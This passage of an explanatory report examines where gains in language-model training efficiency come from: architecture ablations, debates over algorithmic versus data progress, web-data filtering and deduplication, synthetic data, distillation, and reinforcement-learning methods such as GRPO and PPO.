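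The Russian company Yandex adopted KDA, Attention Residuals and Muon for a much smaller model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, trained on 17.5 trillion tokens. Yandex's previous model had three times as many parameters in total and seven times as many active. The new model scored higher than the previous one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (91.1% against 72.6%), but lower on TriviaQA, a test of English general knowledge (79.0% against 84.0%). Yandex also rebuilt its training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

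Yandex trained each candidate configuration from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and found that loss on held-out text poorly predicted how the candidates ranked on benchmarks. Nearly all the multipliers above compare models at equal loss, so a design with a gain of 1.3 may help more or less than that on real tasks.

### Ablating a decade of changes

A statistical study by Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To investigate the sources of this estimated reduction, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent. They retuned the learning rate for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

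| Newer choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the input to each layer | Rescaling its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

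No single change reached a factor of 2, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate the original 2017 Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 3.55, but they measured only 1.33. They attribute this to the components of a design suiting each other, so that one old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in its original setting.

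The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer was much more important. The paper's estimates of a 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶ come from fitting a curve to each design. In the revised paper, the curves are

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The constant 1.9 is the irreducible part of the loss, like E in the 2022 formula. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute by about 2.4.

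At the smallest scale, all the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a combined gain of 7.9. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, data and tokenizers raises it to about 76. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they assign to 2023, the total is far larger:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first factor is the move from the LSTM to a Transformer sized by the scaling rules of 2020. The second is the correction of those rules in 2022, and the third covers all changes whose effect does not depend on scale. The paper's first version gave a total of 6,930, which the revision lowered to 3,360 before rounding. Because the factors multiply, their shares are measured in logarithms. The first two, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total.

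### How far the extrapolation holds

The largest Transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and no run used much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP. The total for 2023 depends on extending the curves another five orders of magnitude. The paper's fits imply that a 2017-type Transformer was about 29 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the 2023 budget, the ratio rises to about 1,300, so a factor of 45 comes from extrapolation alone.

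Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the exponents by a quarter, or about 0.006, while keeping the curve fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 falls within this range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is weak confirmation.

The measured gap between Transformers and LSTMs could be too large or too small. Researchers have spent years learning to tune large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow it. But the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which gave the Transformer little chance to benefit from access to distant words.

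The factor of 3.7 for the 2022 correction also uses the faulty constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later replaced. The corrected constants reduce it to about 2.4. The total stays the same, because the paper calculated the Transformer's factor of 352 by dividing the full LSTM-to-Transformer gain by 3.7, and dividing by 2.4 instead makes the Transformer's factor larger.

The finding that a few scale-dependent changes matter most is more robust than the estimate of the total gain, since it held in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. Forethought used projections from the first version of their paper to show what this finding implies for research on a constant compute budget. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the path of growing training runs, doubling about every 7 months. At a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most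 of that gain came from the Transformer.

How much efficiency seems to improve from one frontier model to the next depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers, all with the same mixture-of-experts design. The series seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs. When the baseline is dense Transformers, every model in the series is twice as efficient, and that advantage never grows. OpenAI already used Transformers in 2020, and nearly all current language models are built on them, so the widening gap with LSTMs can't explain why this year's model beats last year's. Larger training runs can explain it, and so can newer changes whose benefits grow with scale.

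### How much comes from core algorithms

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds on this result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for those they left out, and these limits multiply to 9.

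Much faster estimates are common. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes thinks such figures also include other improvements, chiefly better data and engineering for particular hardware. He suspects some of the engineering gets counted twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and slower communication between them cuts the share of their computing power that it can use from 60% to 40%. Engineers then restore that share to 60%. The developer might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, even though its usable computing power has grown only in proportion to the number of chips.

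As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, core algorithms 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8, which multiply to the roughly 600-fold drop in cost. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most software progress may come from data.

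Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and he offers all this tentatively. His figure for mixture of experts is the easiest to dispute. If the true gain at frontier scale is sevenfold, one of the estimates Forethought cites, his product rises from 9 to 21. That is still only about 45% a year over eight years, far below Amodei's guess.

### Removing obstacles to larger runs

Gains measured at equal compute don't account for whether a developer can use that compute in practice. Gundlach and colleagues point out that several changes with small measured gains, including RMSNorm and the learning-rate schedules, make training more stable. FLOP counts also miss a limitation of the LSTM, which must process a training text one token at a time, while a Transformer can process all the positions at once and keep thousands of chips busy.

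Without QK-Clip, Moonshot could not have used Muon for a model as large as K2. When Yandex used the learning rate that its scaling experiments predicted, the experts' outputs grew unstably, and it had to add a penalty to limit them. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a limit on how fast KDA's summary can fade, which keeps intermediate values in a range that the chips' fastest circuits can handle. These fixes would show little benefit in an ablation on a small model that was already stable.

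This makes architecture work more valuable than Byrnes's factor of 9 suggests, and he partly agrees. He puts techniques that make long texts practical in a separate category, which he considers probably very important but doesn't try to quantify. However, each obstacle can be removed only once. When a developer fixes an instability, it can train a model ten times larger, and outsiders will see the result as a tenfold increase in compute.

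### Magic and Muse Spark

Some developers claim gains much larger than the ablations would suggest. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports that the start-up's recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those behind leading open-weight base models. Magic trained a series of models with budgets from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP and measured their loss per byte on private code, recent research papers and solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. It then fitted a scaling curve to the results and used it to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival's loss.

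| Open base model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29 | 24 | 72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 | 45 | 127 |
| Kimi K2 | 31 | 41 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 | 35 | 15 |

Magic puts the cost of matching DeepSeek V4 Pro at about $500,000, and it then trained a better model for about $4 million. It removed test documents that overlapped with its training data and had another company, Fireworks, check the rivals' scores. However, the comparison covers only the base models' loss.

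Magic could not test the newest systems' base models because they were not available. It instead cites Moonshot's reported 2.5-fold efficiency gain for Kimi K3 over K2, and infers a 3.3-fold gain over K2 from Meta's announcement of Muse Spark, a closed model. Dividing Magic's 31-fold lead over K2 on code by these gains would make Magic about 12 times as efficient as K3 and 9 times as efficient as Muse Spark. These ratios are very rough because the companies used different tests.

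Magic attributes its lead to dozens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Its advantage over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 120-fold on computer science papers but only 21-fold on mathematics papers. There is no obvious reason why a better optimizer would help one subject so much more than the other, but a training mixture rich in computing would. Magic says it prioritized coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so data selection probably explains a good part of the lead. Measuring how much would require an experiment that changes the data and the model separately.

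## Better and synthetic training data

Developers say even less about their training data than about their architectures, so most of the evidence on its effects comes from open corpora. Nearly all of these start from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. To make training text from it, a developer extracts the text of each page, removes duplicates, discards low-quality pages, decides how much of each kind of text to use and saves some of the best for the end of training. Researchers have run ablations on each step with small models.

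### Extracting the text

Web pages contain menus, cookie notices and adverts as well as the main text. Common Crawl provides a plain-text version of each page, but it keeps much of this clutter. *DataComp-LM* (2024) found that this version averaged 2,824 tokens per page on a sample of about 900,000 pages. The extraction programs Resiliparse and Trafilatura reduced the average to 1,329 and 1,179 tokens, mostly by dropping navigation links and standard notices.

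*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports an ablation in which models averaged 40.6% with the ready-made text and between 44.0% and 44.7% with text from three extraction programs. Using an extraction program therefore matters much more than which one the developer picks. In *Dripper* (2025), extracting the text with a small language model instead of Trafilatura raised the average score of models with a billion parameters from 49.7% to 50.8%.

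Extractors with similar scores can still keep different pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the output of three extractors through the same filters, and only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Combining all three gave up to 71% more tokens at about the same benchmark scores, or 58% more after another round of duplicate removal. This helps developers that are running short of text.

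### Removing duplicates

Web data contains many copies because Common Crawl revisits the same pages for years and websites copy each other. Training on the copies uses compute without teaching the model much. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes the data behind its Olmo models, started with 252.6 billion documents. Filtering by simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. Ai2 then cut long passages that recurred across documents, removing another 14% of the text.

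Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion documents to find near-duplicates is infeasible. The usual shortcut, MinHash, condenses each document's short overlapping runs of words into a signature. Similar documents usually get similar signatures, so only pairs with similar signatures need a closer look. For those pairs, the pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two documents. If they are close enough, it keeps only the one from the better source.

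MinHash misses pages that share a template but differ in their details, such as tax calculators for different states. In *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of such pages. They compared documents by meaning instead of wording and removed another 19% of what MinHash had left. This method can easily remove specialised pages by mistake because they share so much vocabulary. Even among the most similar pairs, 37.5% of the matches were false. Requiring a document to match several others before removing it lowered the share of false matches to 28%.

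Deduplication usually improves capability, but its effect is hard to measure. *FineWeb2* (2025) compares models trained on 350 billion tokens before and after deduplication. Most languages improved, but the gains varied widely and were unrelated to how much text a language had. Li and colleagues at Apple ran a second round of deduplication on two versions of their combined corpus and trained 7-billion-parameter models on the results. One model's score rose from 41.3 to 44.1, and the other's fell from 43.1 to 41.8. Most of these changes are probably noise, because the second round removed only 7% to 8% of the tokens.

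### Judging quality

Fixed rules can discard good text along with bad. One common rule rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes pages full of formulas as well as garbled ones. At Meituan, Li and colleagues found that the traditional rules kept 33% of their documents. They loosened the rules to keep 87% and used a model for the finer judgements.

A quality classifier is a small model that learns to tell a sample of good text from ordinary web pages. The best-known open one, from DataComp-LM, used plain-language explanations from Reddit and example answers to instructions as its good text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measured its effect on 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Keeping only the 10% of text that the classifier scored highest raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8.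 Most of the gain came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which rose from 54.6 to 63.1. Four of the ten scores fell slightly.

The same researchers built a classifier that favours pages resembling benchmark questions. Training on the pages it selected took 4.7 times less compute than training on unfiltered text for the same performance, and 1.8 times less than using the DataComp-LM classifier. The DataComp-LM classifier therefore reduces compute by a factor of about 2.6 compared with no filter. According to *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), such filters help mainly by removing bad text at scale, and a tiny set of the best text is too uniform to train on by itself.

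Li and colleagues at Meituan also compared whole corpora, each made with its own pipeline, by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens from each.

| Corpus | Average of ten tests | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3 | 28.0 | 3.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 3.8 |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7 | 36.3 | 2.6 |
| DCLM | 46.3 | 39.2 | 3.7 |
| CuraWeb | 48.1 | 47.2 | 8.2 |

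At equal compute, changing only the training data shifted the MMLU score by 19 points but the average score across tests by less than 4. After a trillion tokens, CuraWeb still led DCLM by about 2 points. CuraWeb's developers ran the comparison and may have tuned their pipeline with tests like these in mind.

### The mixture and the late phase

To choose its mixture, Ai2 trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with the categories in different proportions, and fitted equations that predict test performance from the proportions. It then searched for the best mixture that repeated no category more than about four to seven times. The result was 76% web pages, 14% academic documents, 7% code and small amounts of mathematics and reference text. Ai2 used only about a third of its web documents, but used its code about three times and its mathematical web pages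 more than four times.

Changing the training mixture can teach a model a skill that ordinary web text rarely covers. Li and colleagues at Apple trained a model on a mixture in which 20% of the data came from pages with data tables. Its score on a test of questions about tables was 11.9, compared with 1.1 for a model trained without those pages on twice as many tokens. The gain also depended on how the text was extracted from the pages. With jusText, a program that usually deletes tables, the score was only 1.6.

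After the main run of about 6 trillion tokens, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens of its best text mixed with mathematics and programming problems, questions with answers and examples of following instructions. A last stage added long documents. Ai2 kept the problems and answers out of the main run because there were too few to matter there, and because their strong effect on test scores would have made it hard to compare other data.

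*Does your data spark joy?* (2024), by Blakeney and colleagues, is the best-known ablation measuring the size of this effect. They gave specialised sources more weight at the end of a trillion-token training run. This raised MMLU by up to 6.9 points, GSM8K by 8.3 and a programming test by 6.2, compared with keeping the mixture constant. The best length for this phase was 10% to 20% of the run.

### Patel and Han's experiment

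In September 2026, Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, and his co-author Han compared all the public work on data from 2019 to 2025 with all the public work on models, using one open model recipe and one public corpus for each year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to Ai2's OLMo 2. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

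They trained models from scratch with combinations of recipes and corpora, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens and tuned the learning rates. Every run used the same tokenizer and texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Comparing losses would have been misleading because the corpora differ, so they measured compute-efficiency gains by scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

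At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data was 12.0 times as compute-efficient as the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 one. These gains equal about 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of corpus and recipe at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding one effect for the corpus and one for the recipe accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of a new recipe doesn't seem to depend on a particular corpus. But changing both together gave only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold gain that comes from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

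Results got worse in some years. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The factor of 12 also depends on the choice of test, since tests of programming or long problems would have ranked the corpora differently and produced a different number.

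Their largest budget was one two-millionth of GPT-4's, and they expect the factor for recipes to be too low at frontier scale. It barely reflects changes that help only large models or long texts, or that make very large runs possible, which Patel and Han consider the main value of model research. The 3.7 also leaves out mixture of experts, because OLMo 2 is a dense model.

The factor for data may be too high. Every poor page takes up some of a small model's limited capacity, while a large model may be able to absorb poor pages and still learn from the good ones. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a frontier run would have to repeat it dozens of times. The experiment left out synthetic data, expert-written text and new sources, so it mostly measured how well people select from the same crawl.

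### Strict filters or more text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether large models need filtered data. They made five filtered versions of a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of it. They trained models of several sizes, often repeating the same text many times. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did best when trained on the unfiltered sample.

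Even junk text did little lasting damage. When the researchers added pages with their words shuffled, amounting to twice the original text, the 330-million-parameter model reached a lower loss than it did without them. A shuffled page about France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn something from it.

This takes a very large amount of compute, though. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text needed one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion before it beat a model trained on text from a moderately strict filter. For the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text overtakes filtered text at about 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 700 times Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next run. The true figure may be lower, because smaller pools need less compute to reach that point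 and the full crawl has much less distinct text than its size suggests. By Meituan's count, more than three quarters of the documents in the raw crawl are exact copies.

A developer can also loosen a filter without abandoning it. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to 30% at 10²³. The researchers fitted the curve

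best share (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the training compute. Extended far beyond the data, it reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice GPT-4's budget. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 10³⁰, because the text came from Nemotron-CC, a corpus that Nvidia had already cleaned and deduplicated. The researchers also warn that the curve may have a different shape near 100%. Taken together, the two studies suggest that frontier developers should clean the web thoroughly but then keep much more of it than a small experiment would recommend.

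Repeating good text works better than Patel and Han feared, at least for small models. Earlier work found that returns fall quickly after about four passes through the same text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that small German-language models kept improving well beyond four passes through a strictly filtered corpus, and stayed ahead of models trained only on fresh, unfiltered text. Doubling training from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the score of a billion-parameter model by 2.1 points, more than twice the gain of a model a third the size.

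Filtering also helped the 7-billion-parameter models above, which each took about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, 6,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. The twelvefold gain probably shrinks with scale, but there is little reason to think it disappears.

### Rephrased and generated text

Synthetic data gives developers more training text without more web pages. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing page, for example as an encyclopedia entry or as questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the model must write well but needs little knowledge of its own. In Nemotron-CC, an open dataset from Nvidia, 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rephrased. Nvidia used a model to rewrite the lowest-quality pages once, to clean them up, and the highest-quality pages in five styles.

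*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) suggests why several styles help. In preliminary runs, models trained on four near-copies of each document scored 37.4 on MMLU, while models trained on one copy four times scored 32.4. This fits the idea that a model learns more from seeing a fact in new words than from seeing the same words again.

A developer can also have a model write new text from scratch, such as textbook chapters, exercises and worked solutions. This can fill in subjects that the web covers poorly, but the model's mistakes go into the text too. For code, the developer can run the program and keep only what passes its tests. For mathematics, it can compare the final answer with a known one or keep answers that several attempts agree on. Ordinary prose has no such test, so developers rely on quality classifiers or a second model as judge. Benchmark questions can also leak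 into the text, and the usual check, which looks for matching runs of words, misses questions that a model has rephrased.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) reports on more than 1,000 models trained to find the best mix of synthetic and natural text. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on web text. With a large data budget, models trained on one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast. The best share of rephrased text varied with model size and data budget but settled at around 30%. Using a model larger than about 8 billion parameters to generate the synthetic text didn't reliably improve results, so the method takes fairly little compute.

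Textbook-style text did worse. Models trained on it alone had notably higher loss on many kinds of text, and mixtures that contained it showed signs of model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when models learn from other models' output. Models produce rare patterns too seldom, so a model trained on their text sees fewer of those patterns than the web contains. Rephrased text caused no such decline at the scales Kang and colleagues considered, perhaps because each page is based on something a person wrote. But they studied only one round of training on synthetic text, and frontier developers have now trained several generations of models partly on earlier models' text.

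### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher, usually a stronger model. It can train on text the teacher wrote, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The probabilities contain more information because they show which other words would have been reasonable, while text shows only the one chosen.

In an early example from Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an older Google language model, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. This apparent efficiency gain of more than 30-fold excludes the compute used to train BERT, the teacher model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that a developer who has to train a teacher for just one student should generally train the student in the ordinary way instead. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already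 exists or has many students.

Leading companies often have a stronger model to use as a teacher, because they keep stronger models than they release. The student's own FLOP count may leave out the compute used to train the teacher or generate synthetic text, so some apparent progress in data comes from compute the developer used earlier.

### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, shares Byrnes's view that much of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is really better data. He says few new algorithms have had a large effect in the last few years, apart from RL on tasks with checkable answers, while training data has changed completely, from nearly raw web pages to text chosen or written to teach the skills developers wanted. Epoch AI calls this the best argument it knows for the importance of data.

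One of his examples is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is far stronger than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, though their architectures are nearly the same. Alibaba reported 36 trillion training tokens and Meta 2 trillion, so a Qwen3 model had 18 times the pretraining compute of a Llama 2 model of the same size. Alibaba also trained Qwen3 with RL to reason. Better data surely helped, but with these other differences, the example can't show by how much.

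Millidge also proposed a better test, which was to train old and new designs on old and new data at fixed compute. He expected the data to matter more. Patel and Han ran nearly that experiment and found that data made a much larger difference than design. Millidge seems to be right for small models and easy tests in English.

The measured gain from better data is still too small to account for the estimated progress in software. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress of all kinds, including post-training, has been about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. At tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released nearly six years apart, would differ about a million-fold in efficiency. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from better selection of web text over a similar period. Synthetic data and distillation could add a good deal more, but Epoch AI points out that some researchers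 tried to exclude models trained that way and still found very fast progress. Either other things matter a lot, such as post-training and changes whose benefits grow with scale, or the estimates of software progress are too high.

Epoch AI does find that models improved considerably during a year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain that more easily than algorithms whose benefits come from larger runs.

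The answer also depends on how progress is measured. A better corpus may greatly improve answers to science questions but barely change the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary web text, so studies based on loss tend to underestimate the contribution of data. Millidge presents his argument as mostly a judgement from experience, and he expects algorithms to matter more as the easy gains from data run out.

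### Paying experts, and the supply of text

Developers now buy much of the data they can't find. Companies such as Surge AI and Scale AI hire doctors, scientists and other specialists to write difficult questions, model answers and step-by-step reasoning. According to Epoch AI, Surge AI's revenue had passed $1 billion by August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, including RL environments. Developers presumably think the data is worth the money, but no public ablation measures how much it improves a model per dollar spent.

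Expert writing can't replace the web in pretraining because there is far too little of it. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for all the text on the internet, but most of that is repetitive or poor. The strict DataComp-LM filter leaves 3.8 trillion tokens, and Ai2's deduplicated pool of English web pages has about 8 trillion. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next run will use 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 60 tokens per active parameter, such a run would use about 120 trillion tokens, but four passes over Ai2's pool would supply only 32 trillion.

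Frontier developers also have other languages, far more code, licensed books and transcripts, so their shortage is probably less severe. They can recover more of the web with several extractors, as Li and colleagues at Apple did, or process documents that earlier pipelines ignored. Ai2 got nearly a trillion tokens from academic PDFs. Each of these sources gives a large gain only once. Rephrasing is also limited, because synthetic text that makes up a third of the mixture extends the natural text by only half. Looser filters could supply the most text, but they would lose some of the efficiency gained by filtering.

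Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) looks at a different shortage, the lack of recorded examples of people doing their jobs. If AI systems needed millions of examples for every occupation, collecting them could take years or decades. Forethought expects such shortages to slow AI progress but doubts they would stop it from accelerating. Patel and Han add that much past research on text datasets consisted of filtering text in a new way, training a small model on the result and checking its score, work that AI systems could do largely by themselves.

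## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Larger runs, better architectures and better data all lower a base model's pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the finished base model, so it doesn't affect that loss. Kaplan describes RL as the stage that teaches a model, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. RL works best on tasks that a computer can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with tests. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, performance improved most on these kinds of tasks when OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1.

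### How GRPO works

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is the most common method in open research. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a scorer gives each one a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

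advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm changes the parameters to make every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely.

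A limit keeps any one update from going too far. For each token, the algorithm calculates ρ, the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. With A as the advantage, the token adds this amount to the total that training tries to increase:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, a token adds nothing more to the objective once its probability has risen by 20% in a correct answer or fallen by 20% in a wrong one. The model then writes new answers and the process repeats.

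When all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem half the time produces both successes and failures in 99% of groups of eight, but a model that solves it 1% of the time does so in only 8% of groups. RL therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty and a base model that already solves them occasionally.

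DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to its base model, with no example solutions. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

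### When a critic helps

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a coding agent finds the faulty function but then writes a bad fix, GRPO penalizes the search as much as the fix. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), can score the two separately because it trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt. If the predicted chance of success rises from 20% to 60% when the agent finds the faulty function, PPO credits the steps that found it.

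The critic takes compute to train, and its predictions can be wrong. A larger batch of attempts averages out random noise but not a critic's systematic errors, so PPO should have its biggest advantage when attempts are few. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 or 16 attempts. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO did at least as well as every version of PPO. On longer tasks, in which an agent types commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 or 512. With batches of 2,048, the methods tied, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

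In simple control experiments, Wei and colleagues varied only the length of the task. With 5 actions per task, GRPO needed a batch of 4 attempts to overtake a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. With 200 actions, it needed 65,536. Critics may therefore become more useful as developers train agents on longer tasks, although the language models in these experiments had only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

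### How returns grow with RL compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance improves during RL. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the RL compute and A is now the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With made-up values of R₀ = 30%, A = 60% and B = 1, the pass rate is 45% at C_mid and 57% at nine times as much compute. A further tenfold increase in compute adds less than 3 points.

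Researchers combined the best of the existing methods they tested into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train a model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This makes RL more predictable, at least for new problems similar to those in training.

The performance ceiling of RL depends on the training recipe. In one ablation, calculating the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and these mismatches had been distorting the updates. A developer unaware of the problem could easily have mistaken 52% for the limit of what RL could achieve. As with architectures, the benefit of a change depends on the rest of the design. Removing this fix from the finished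 ScaleRL recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, because other parts of the recipe made training less sensitive to such mismatches.

Allowing longer answers and using larger batches slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. A bigger model raised it much further. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A flattening curve therefore shows diminishing gains from one combination of model, problems and recipe, and a developer can get a new curve by changing any of them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses chess to study how pretraining affects the curve.

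Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he analysed charts that OpenAI published with o1 and o3. In the o1 chart, 100 times more RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, whereas 100 times more inference-time compute produced the same gain. Ord argues that developers could afford such large increases in RL compute only because they started from a very low base, and that further increases will soon become impractical.

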